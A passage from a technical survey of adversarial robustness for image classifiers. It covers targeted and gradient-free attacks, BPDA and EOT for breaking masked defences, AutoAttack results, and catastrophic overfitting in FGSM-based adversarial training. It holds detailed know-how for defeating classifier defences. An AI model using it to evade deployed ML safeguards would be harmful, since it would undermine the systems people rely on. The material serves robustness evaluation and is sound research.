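The margin's gradient accounts for only one rival class, the current runner-up, which may not be the class the attacker can reach. In the earlier three-class example, the third class can overtake the first at a distance of 0.02, but the runner-up can do so only at 0.025. With a budget of 0.022, an attack on the margin targets the runner-up, which stays at least 0.18 behind, so the attack fails unless its direction also happens to help the third class. Cross-entropy has a similar problem because it gives the runner-up 97% of the weight. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues describe this in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* as a fault of the first few steps, after which the attack may never reach the vulnerable class.

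The attacker can instead fix one wrong class $j$, maximise $f_j - f_y$, and repeat this for every $j$. The MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) does this. It lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, about three points below the figure first reported.

Targeting every class takes more computation as the number of classes grows, so Croce and Hein target only the nine with the largest logits. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts, in one case by 12.5 points. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better. Sriramanan and colleagues avoid cycling through classes. They add to the margin loss the squared distance between the network's output probabilities for the perturbed and clean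 images, and reduce the weight of this term to zero during the attack. Early steps then favour the classes whose probabilities have already changed the most.

### Parts without a usable gradient

Some networks contain an operation with no informative derivative, such as rounding pixel values, which has zero slope almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced an attack on such networks called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real network forwards, but replaces the operation with a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient. If a defence cleans up the image before classification and returns almost the same image, the identity function can serve as the replacement. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but any misclassification it finds is genuine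 because the forward pass is unaltered.

Ordinary ReLU and max-pooling layers cause a milder form of the problem, the third of the causes found by Lee and Chandrakasan. In one network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed the largest value in 20.6% of the pooling windows. The gradient at the clean image does not reflect these switches. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, in the backward pass only. On a house-number classifier, this lowered robust accuracy against FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%, but against PGD only from 4.1% to 3.8%. The change helped PGD less because its shorter steps switch fewer units at a time.

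With softplus, FGSM reaches the correct corner in the original two-input network for any $\beta$ below about 37, including the earlier value of 10. The same replacement works on the version with 3,072 inputs, where random restarts have almost no chance of succeeding.

If a defence adds noise or transforms the image at random, one gradient reflects only one random draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradients from many draws before each step. Other defences pass the image through a long optimisation loop, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues attack these by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting image unchanged.

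An attacker can also attack without the network's gradients. They can estimate slopes by making small changes to the input and comparing outputs, or try random changes and keep those that help. They can also use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial images on a different network and tries them on the target.

### Gradient masking

The term gradient masking comes from work on transfer attacks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used it for defences that leave a network without useful gradients. The paper's attacker sends images to the target network, records the predicted classes, trains a substitute network on these labels, and runs FGSM on the substitute.

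They tested it against defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened output probabilities. FGSM did badly when applied directly to the distilled network, but images made on the substitute fooled it at every setting they tried. Carlini and Wagner later traced the direct attack's failure to very large differences between logits, which drive the cross-entropy loss to zero. Training on FGSM images with a small budget also produced masking, which the next section covers.

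Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed robustness, without certificates, against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for masking that results from the design of the defence. Using BPDA, EOT and the change of variables, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly, and reduced robust accuracy to zero on four of the seven. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept a robust accuracy of 47%.

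Those defences contained randomness, long loops or operations without useful derivatives, so a careful reader could have suspected masking from the design. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found masking in a network without any of these features. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier with frozen weights, then trained the denoiser on adversarial images for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The combined network is fully differentiable, and a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow, runs around the denoiser.

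A ResNet-18 with this front end classified 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy only to 88%. Because the front end hardly alters the image, Boytsov and colleagues then treated it as the identity when computing gradients. This form of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% with only ten steps per start.

A function can stay very close to the identity and still have a misleading slope. For example, $h(x) = x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, yet its slope, $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, swings between −4 and 6. Over a move of 8/255, the path integral of this slope is within 0.002 of the distance moved, because the swings cancel. An attack that samples the slope at single points often gets the wrong sign. The example shows that a differentiable function can still cause masking, though Boytsov and colleagues did not establish that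 their front end behaves like this.

### AutoAttack

Since no one attack is reliable, Croce and Hein combined four and fixed all their settings, so that an evaluator cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and no restarts.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
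- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs and may query it 5,000 times.

The targeted version of FAB, Croce and Hein's 2019 attack, works on one boundary at a time, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of classes.

AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of 49 networks from published defences. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

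| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Defence A | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Defence B | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Defence C | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Defence D | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

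The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results on the first network. On each of the others, at least one attack failed badly while another succeeded. For Defence A, almost every coordinate of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four.

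*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and other work from that year still treat AutoAttack as the standard test. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to compare activation functions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that measured robustness depends heavily on an attack's settings and implementation, which is the reason to prefer a fixed package.

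Defences that process the image before classification usually need attacks built for them. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct the image. One did well against attacks using gradients computed through the compression, but its robust accuracy collapsed under BPDA and gradient-free attacks. Another, designed for realistic reconstructions, remained much more robust. PGD using this defence's true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on it, as expected if those gradients were informative. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey, lists incorrect gradients through diffusion-based image cleaning as a newer source of gradient masking. It finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent systems.

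AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Against a network with Boytsov and colleagues' front end, its gradient attacks left 75% of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack left only 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then built ensembles of three such networks that answer each query with one member chosen at random, which also defeats Square Attack. One ensemble classified 90.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined, compared with 71.1% for the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at the time. Its accuracy fell to 18.2% on adversarial images made by attacking the classifiers without their front ends. RobustBench does not accept randomised networks, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one.

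### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step attack has more chances to find a harmful direction, so it has probably got stuck.
- An attack without gradients beats one with them. On the ResNet-18 with the front end, Square Attack left 1% and PGD 88%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, PGD with estimated slopes left 53% and PGD with true gradients 42%, which is the normal order.
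- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success, as with the ballot classifiers.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified, although it could replace any image with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. In the original two-input network, the class changes at about 10% of the points in the square, yet PGD from the clean input misses all of them.

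Many papers have treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not rely on masking, although Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may be incomplete. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network at a strength learned during training, shows none of the five signs. On a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, it raised robust accuracy against ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but do not claim that this would catch every case.

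The two-input network, enlarged to 3,072 inputs, passes all five checks without any randomness, yet raising every coordinate by 0.17 changes the class. FGSM, PGD and a search that changes one coordinate at a time, keeping only the changes that lower the margin, all stop at the same point. The margin there falls steadily as the budget grows, and without pixel limits it eventually drops below zero. Random sampling finds no change of class.

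For a few small networks, the true share of robust images is known, so researchers can measure how much an attack misses. Lee and Chandrakasan used an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, on which an exact solver had found that 52.40% of the test images were robust at a budget of 0.4. After PGD, 54.96% were still classified correctly. Correcting for all the causes of attack failure they identified lowered this to 54.09%, and they could not explain the remaining gap of 1.69 points.

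## What happens when a network is trained against FGSM

Adversarial training with FGSM replaces the inner maximum of the min-max problem with the loss at a single point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta, x),\; y\big)\Big].$$

FGSM computes the perturbation from the network's own gradient, so the perturbation depends on the weights $\theta$. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can make the loss low throughout the allowed set, which makes the network robust. Or it can change the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points to a corner of the set where the loss is low, while the loss stays high elsewhere in the set.

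The two-input networks from the section on FGSM show that a small change in one weight can be enough to make FGSM miss the worst case. They differ only in the weight on $b$, which is −0.1 in the first network and +0.1 in the second. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM finds the worst corner for the first network, where the cross-entropy loss is 1.45. For the second, it picks $(0.3, -0.3)$, where the loss is only 0.37, although the true maximum is still 1.40. A training step on the first network pushes the weight upwards, because the step treats the perturbation as fixed and $b$ is positive at that corner. Once the weight is positive, FGSM switches corners and training steps push it back down. The example therefore shows that the shortcut exists, but not that training would settle there.

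### Early reports

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with half of each batch replaced by one-step adversarial images. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, so it does not use the true label. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
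|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, raising the loss | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training made the network almost as accurate on one-step adversarial images as on clean ones (77.6%), but gave it practically no protection against multi-step attacks.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, so the attack made the images easier to classify. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and they suggested that the network had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. The effect vanished when they used attacks without access to the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports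 label leaking even without true labels, and suggests instead that it happens because a small step in the FGSM direction can lower the loss after one-step training.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) described the shortcut formally. If the network is flexible enough, the FGSM training objective has at least two global minima. One is a robust network, and the other, which the paper calls degenerate, is a network whose loss at the FGSM point is far below the true maximum over the allowed perturbations.

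They then looked for signs of the degenerate minimum in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine between one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), which suggests that a flat loss surface was not what weakened the attack.

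Training against FGSM left the network vulnerable to other perturbations. Its error rate was 26.6% under FGSM, but 64.8% under a random-sign step followed by a gradient step, each using half the allowed perturbation. Two gradient steps of the same sizes gave an error rate of only 58.3%, so the gradient at the clean image was less effective than random signs for choosing the first step. Perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave an error rate of 36.3%, also higher than under FGSM computed on the trained network itself.

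If this incentive causes the problem, removing it should help. Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, whose gradients the training could not alter. The one-step attack then reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, depending on which fixed networks they used, so the linear estimate regained much of its earlier quality. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 33%. The networks still failed against attacks that used their own gradients and either took several steps or began with a random step.

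Mądry and colleagues also reported that FGSM training produces robust networks only when the budget is small.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (2020) revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed set. It also named a failure of this training, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0% even on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting harms only results on new images. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses.

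Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measured it on test images. Their main measure of linearity is gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\, \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniform random noise within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. The collapse came around epoch 23, and everything changed within one epoch:

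| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who tested this network only with FGSM would conclude that its robustness had doubled. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also fell sharply, so the two attacks no longer moved the image in similar directions.

FGSM training works at first because networks start out nearly linear. The ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85 before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that very wide single-layer convolutional networks with random weights have an alignment of at least 0.5 for any perturbation budget, and close to 1 for small budgets. This agrees with the theorems on random networks.

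### One filter in a small network

Shallow networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters at a budget of 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way. The network was small enough for them to find the cause. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbours. The filter and the weights on its output then grew far larger than the rest. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

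The standard Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. The result is zero in an evenly coloured area, however bright it is. Noise doesn't cancel this way. If each pixel changes by a uniform random amount of up to 10/255, the filter's output has a standard deviation of about 0.10, more than twice the budget.

In the trained network, this filter's output was mostly negative on a clean image, so most of its ReLU units were off. Adding noise turned nearly half of them on. Only units that are on contribute to the gradient, so the clean and noisy images had gradients from largely different units. For a network with one filter and equal output weights, the gradient alignment is

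$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}\; n_{\text{noisy}}}},$$

where the counts are the numbers of units that are on for both images, for the clean one and for the noisy one. If 10 of 1,000 units are on for the clean image and 500 for the noisy one, the alignment is at most $10/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.14$. The two-input network has the same fault on a smaller scale, since its steep part lies behind a unit that is off at the clean input.

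For deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Why a random start helps, and when it fails

Random-start FGSM first moves the image by uniform noise $\eta$ within the budget, takes a step of size $\alpha$ from there, and clips the total to the budget:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x+\eta)\big).$$

*Fast is better than free* recommends $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ and attributes the benefit to more varied perturbations. Plain FGSM reaches only the corners of the allowed cube, while the random version also reaches its interior.

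Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but moving every final perturbation to a corner. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM without early stopping. Training only on corners therefore doesn't harm robustness if the attack finds good ones.

They argue instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. With $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, the size of the change to a coordinate is $\epsilon$ 62.5% of the time and otherwise between $0.25\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The root-mean-square change per coordinate is about $0.89\epsilon$, or roughly 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. The curvature bound on the error of the linear estimate grows with the squared length of the perturbation, so the random start lowers it by about 21%.

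If length is what matters, a shorter step without a random start should work as well. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for random-start FGSM. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

A reduction of 11% helps only a little. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest budget at which training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Early stopping prevents the drop to 0%, but at 16/255 random-start training with early stopping reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

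However, length cannot be the whole explanation. At a budget of 9/255, random-start perturbations are typically 8/255 per coordinate. Plain FGSM training collapses at that size, but random-start training did not. On ImageNet, the result was the opposite. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this may be chance.

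*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that the random start helps a network recover after a collapse has begun, because noise can still lead the attack to a harmful direction. In the paper's test, training used plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows that recovering from collapses is enough to make a network robust, but it doesn't show that the random start works by helping the network recover.

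A random start also fails to prevent the collapse when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. The outcome also depends on the data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested N-FGSM, a later version with stronger noise and no clipping, on a set of medical images called PathMNIST. N-FGSM finished with 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the paper's own method, which adapts the step size to the measured curvature, reached 35.54%.

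### Accuracy that rises and falls with the step size

Teymourian and colleagues also tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255, rather than falling steadily as the step grew, as one would expect. In the opposite direction, accuracy stayed high at 2/255 and dropped at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting.

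This is possible because training on FGSM images controls only the path integral over the full step, which is the total change in loss. The loss can rise steeply over the first part of the path and fall over the rest, and the two contributions cancel. Suppose that the loss has changed by $s\,t(1-t)$ at a fraction $t$ of the full step. The linear estimate at the clean image gives a rise of $s$ for the full step, but the true change is zero. Halfway along, the loss has risen by $s/4$, which may be enough to change the predicted class.

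Ten years earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had noticed that networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each training image. Their network still failed against iterative attacks, which suggests that varying the perturbation's size is not enough if a single gradient always sets its direction.

According to Teymourian and colleagues, the bend forms shortly before the collapse. The decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and its FGSM version, leaving a region between or beside them that the network still classifies correctly. Within a few more batches, the network misclassifies points in that region, and PGD finds them.

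The cosine between the gradient the attack uses and the gradient at the perturbed image tracks this bending. The backward pass of the training step can supply the second gradient, so the measurement takes almost no extra computation. In one run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies separated visibly at about batch 3,825. This gap of about 50 batches is much shorter than an epoch, so a check once per epoch would usually miss the warning.

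### The weights during the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights instead of the loss surface around an image. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and every 100 batches saved the weights, along with a running average of them weighted toward recent values and covering roughly the last 2,000 batches. In three runs, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21.

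In the 100 batches between two saved versions of the network, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Over the same 100 batches, the averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD and a cosine of at least 0.75.

Measurements every 50 batches again showed a short warning period, with the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. After the collapse, measured robust accuracy was as high as 86% under PGD with only three steps. A weak multi-step attack can therefore miss the collapse, as FGSM does.

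The images became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the initially robust ones did so at least 100 batches before the median image. This early group started with smaller margins, with a median of 1.02 against 1.62 for the others. A second, independently trained network lost its robustness on the images in a partly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

To find out why training does not repair the damage, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current values and recomputed the attack at each point. After the collapse, this move removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that almost nothing pulls the weights back, so they drift under the random noise of training.

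A 7.5% change is larger than it sounds. Pan's training uses label smoothing of 0.4, which gives part of the target probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, and a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. If Pan's measurement includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the difference between those two values.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as networks trained with PGD and averaged weights (50.49%).

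Only one of the four protected runs used a reset, so the best evidence comes from variations on that run. With a threshold of eight points, it finished at 50.61%. With ten points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without detection, gave 49.99%. The method can also miss a collapse. One network kept a high validation accuracy under ten-step PGD while its test accuracy under 50 steps fell to about 26%.

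These runs supplemented FGSM training with penalties on the difference between the logits of clean and perturbed images, and the resets depend on these penalties. With plain FGSM, resets gave only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as keeping the best averaged weights from an ordinary run. Pan attributes this to a persistent push on the weights that eventually shifts their average too.

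That concession weakens the explanation of collapse as random drift, because Pan measured the drift on plain FGSM training. An average of the weights would also follow a random walk eventually, after a delay. In 11 published CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in 4 runs and did not collapse within 100 epochs in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs.

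### Bent surfaces, triggers and drift

Another explanation is that the collapse works like a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain such patterns, so the network can identify the class from the perturbation without becoming robust.

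One test of the idea kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class's average. Random-start training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 normally ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, accuracy was 33.99% under PGD but only 14.76% under AutoAttack. Label leaking fits this explanation well, since a perturbation that makes images easier to classify must carry useful information.

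Other results are harder to explain with triggers alone:

- PGD also uses the true label, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner version produces perturbations of the same form as FGSM's. Training on them did not collapse.
- Kurakin and colleagues' main network never saw perturbations computed from true labels, yet Tramèr and colleagues found the same misleading gradients in it.
- A trigger might be too faint to help at 2/255, but this would not explain why accuracy drops sharply there. The loss surface must also bend.
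- Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations from different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped after it. They conclude that the class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbation.

The penalty experiment does not settle the matter either, because forcing perturbations within a class to differ may also change the loss surface's curvature.

The surface-bending and weight-drift explanations are compatible, since the first describes the loss around an image and the second describes how the weights reached that state. They differ on whether training rewards the collapse. Pan's nearly flat training loss suggests that training hardly rewards it. Three other results suggest that it does: accuracy under the training attack doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, resets failed on plain FGSM, and Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with perturbations from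 fixed networks.

It is also unclear how concentrated the weight changes are. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalising them prevented the collapse in all three runs. Pan restored the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most to their earlier values, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. In a deep network, the damage seems to be spread much more widely than in the four-filter example.

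The most direct test of the surface explanation is to penalise the bending and leave the one-step attack unchanged. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GradAlign, which penalises low gradient alignment during training, and their networks did not collapse even at 32/255. But Zhao and colleagues report that all three of their GradAlign runs collapsed at 16/255.

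## Training penalties on the error of the linear estimate

If one-step training fails because the loss is nonlinear inside the allowed set, penalizing the nonlinearity might prevent the failure. The simplest penalties depend only on the gradient at the training image. Later ones compare the loss or its gradient at two or more points.

### Penalties on the gradient at the data point

The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko adds up the squared differences between the gradients of every pair of logits:

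$$\Omega(x) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j\neq k}\big\|\nabla (f_j-f_k)(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Training uses the average of $\Omega$ over the training images. The cross-entropy loss rewards a large lead for the true class, and the penalty keeps the leads from changing quickly near the image. In their experiments, the penalty enlarged both the guaranteed radii and the smallest adversarial perturbations they could find, with little or no loss of accuracy.

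Training on such a penalty requires differentiating an input gradient with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation does this by backpropagating through the backward pass that computed the gradient. It takes more time and memory than an ordinary training step.

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee depends on the largest gradient difference anywhere in a ball around the image, and they use the value at the image as a proxy for it. The proxy can be very poor. Remove the two linear terms from the earlier two-input network, so that its margin is

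$$g(a,b) = 1 - 4\max(0,\; a+b-0.1).$$

The gradient at the clean input is now zero, and so is the penalty. Under the linear estimate, no perturbation changes the margin, but at $(0.3, 0.3)$ the margin is −1. The penalty would not help reduce the weight of 4 during training either, because the unit is off at the clean input, so its weights do not affect the gradient there.

### A bound with two terms

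The missing quantity is the error of the linear estimate over the whole allowed set. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define it as

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\langle\nabla L(x),\delta\rangle\big|.$$

To bound the change in loss, write it as the linear estimate plus whatever the estimate misses. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the missing part is at most $\gamma$, so every allowed perturbation satisfies

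$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \le |\langle\nabla L(x),\delta\rangle| + \gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

Under a maximum-norm budget, the first term on the right is at most $\epsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_1$. The loss therefore never exceeds $L(x)+\epsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_1+\gamma$.

The same argument applies to the margin. In the original two-input network with a budget of 0.3, the margin's $\gamma$ is 2.00, reached at $(0.3, 0.3)$. By the bound, the margin can fall by at most 0.18 + 2.00 = 2.18, and the true worst fall is 2.12.

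The loss at the FGSM point also falls short of the true maximum by at most $2\gamma$, because it is at least $L(x)+\epsilon\|\nabla L(x)\|_1-\gamma$.

### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues turn the two terms into a training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,|\langle\nabla L(x),\delta^*\rangle|\Big].$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation with the largest gap between the true change and the linear estimate, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties. The method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), trains on the clean loss plus these penalties instead of on the loss on adversarial images.

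The objective is slightly weaker than the bound because it penalises the linear estimate only at $\delta^*$. If we apply the objective to the margin of the two-input network, $\delta^*$ is $(0.3, 0.3)$. The linear estimate there has size 0.12, but the largest linear estimate is 0.18, at a different corner.

Finding $\gamma$ is a maximisation problem, and Qin and colleagues search for it much as PGD searches for a high loss. Up to sign, the gradient of the gap is $\nabla L(x+\delta)-\nabla L(x)$, so each step needs one new gradient, $\nabla L(x+\delta)$. The difference is zero at $\delta=0$, so the search needs a random start. It then takes a few steps with the Adam optimiser, returning to the allowed set after each one. The networks use softplus instead of ReLU because the argument assumes a smooth loss.

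Penalising $\gamma$ alone should also reduce the gradient, because cross-entropy is curved even when the logits are linear. For example, if a two-class linear classifier has a margin of 1 and the perturbation budget can lower it by 2, the worst perturbation raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31, but the linear estimate predicts a rise of only 0.54. $\gamma$ is therefore 0.46 for the loss, even though the linear estimate of the margin is exact. Making the classifier less steep would reduce $\gamma$.

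Qin and colleagues derive a general version of this relation for cross-entropy,

$$|\langle\nabla L(x),\delta\rangle|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma+|e(\delta)|\big)},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class and $e(\delta)$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Since they do not bound $e(\delta)$, this is a reason to expect $\gamma$ alone to work, not a guarantee. In practice, the gradient term helped. Adding it raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.30% to 47.00% on ImageNet.

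### Measurements from 2019

Qin and colleagues first measured $\gamma$ in networks trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. They used 50 search steps for each measurement. The last column gives accuracy under their strongest attack, which targets every wrong class in turn with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

| PGD steps in training | Approximate $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
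|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A $\gamma$ of 10 is very large for this loss, since a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of 2.30. If the true $\gamma$ at an image is 0.1, the loss at the FGSM point is within 0.2 of the maximum.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two PGD steps at the same budget, using a different training schedule and a step size of half the budget, so training with two steps does not always fail.

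The next table compares four training methods on a Wide-ResNet-28-8 with softplus activations. TRADES penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed images, and CURE penalises curvature. The weak attack takes 20 sign-gradient steps. The strong attack targets the margin with 200 steps and 20 starts. The very strong attack is the first table's attack on every class.

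| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
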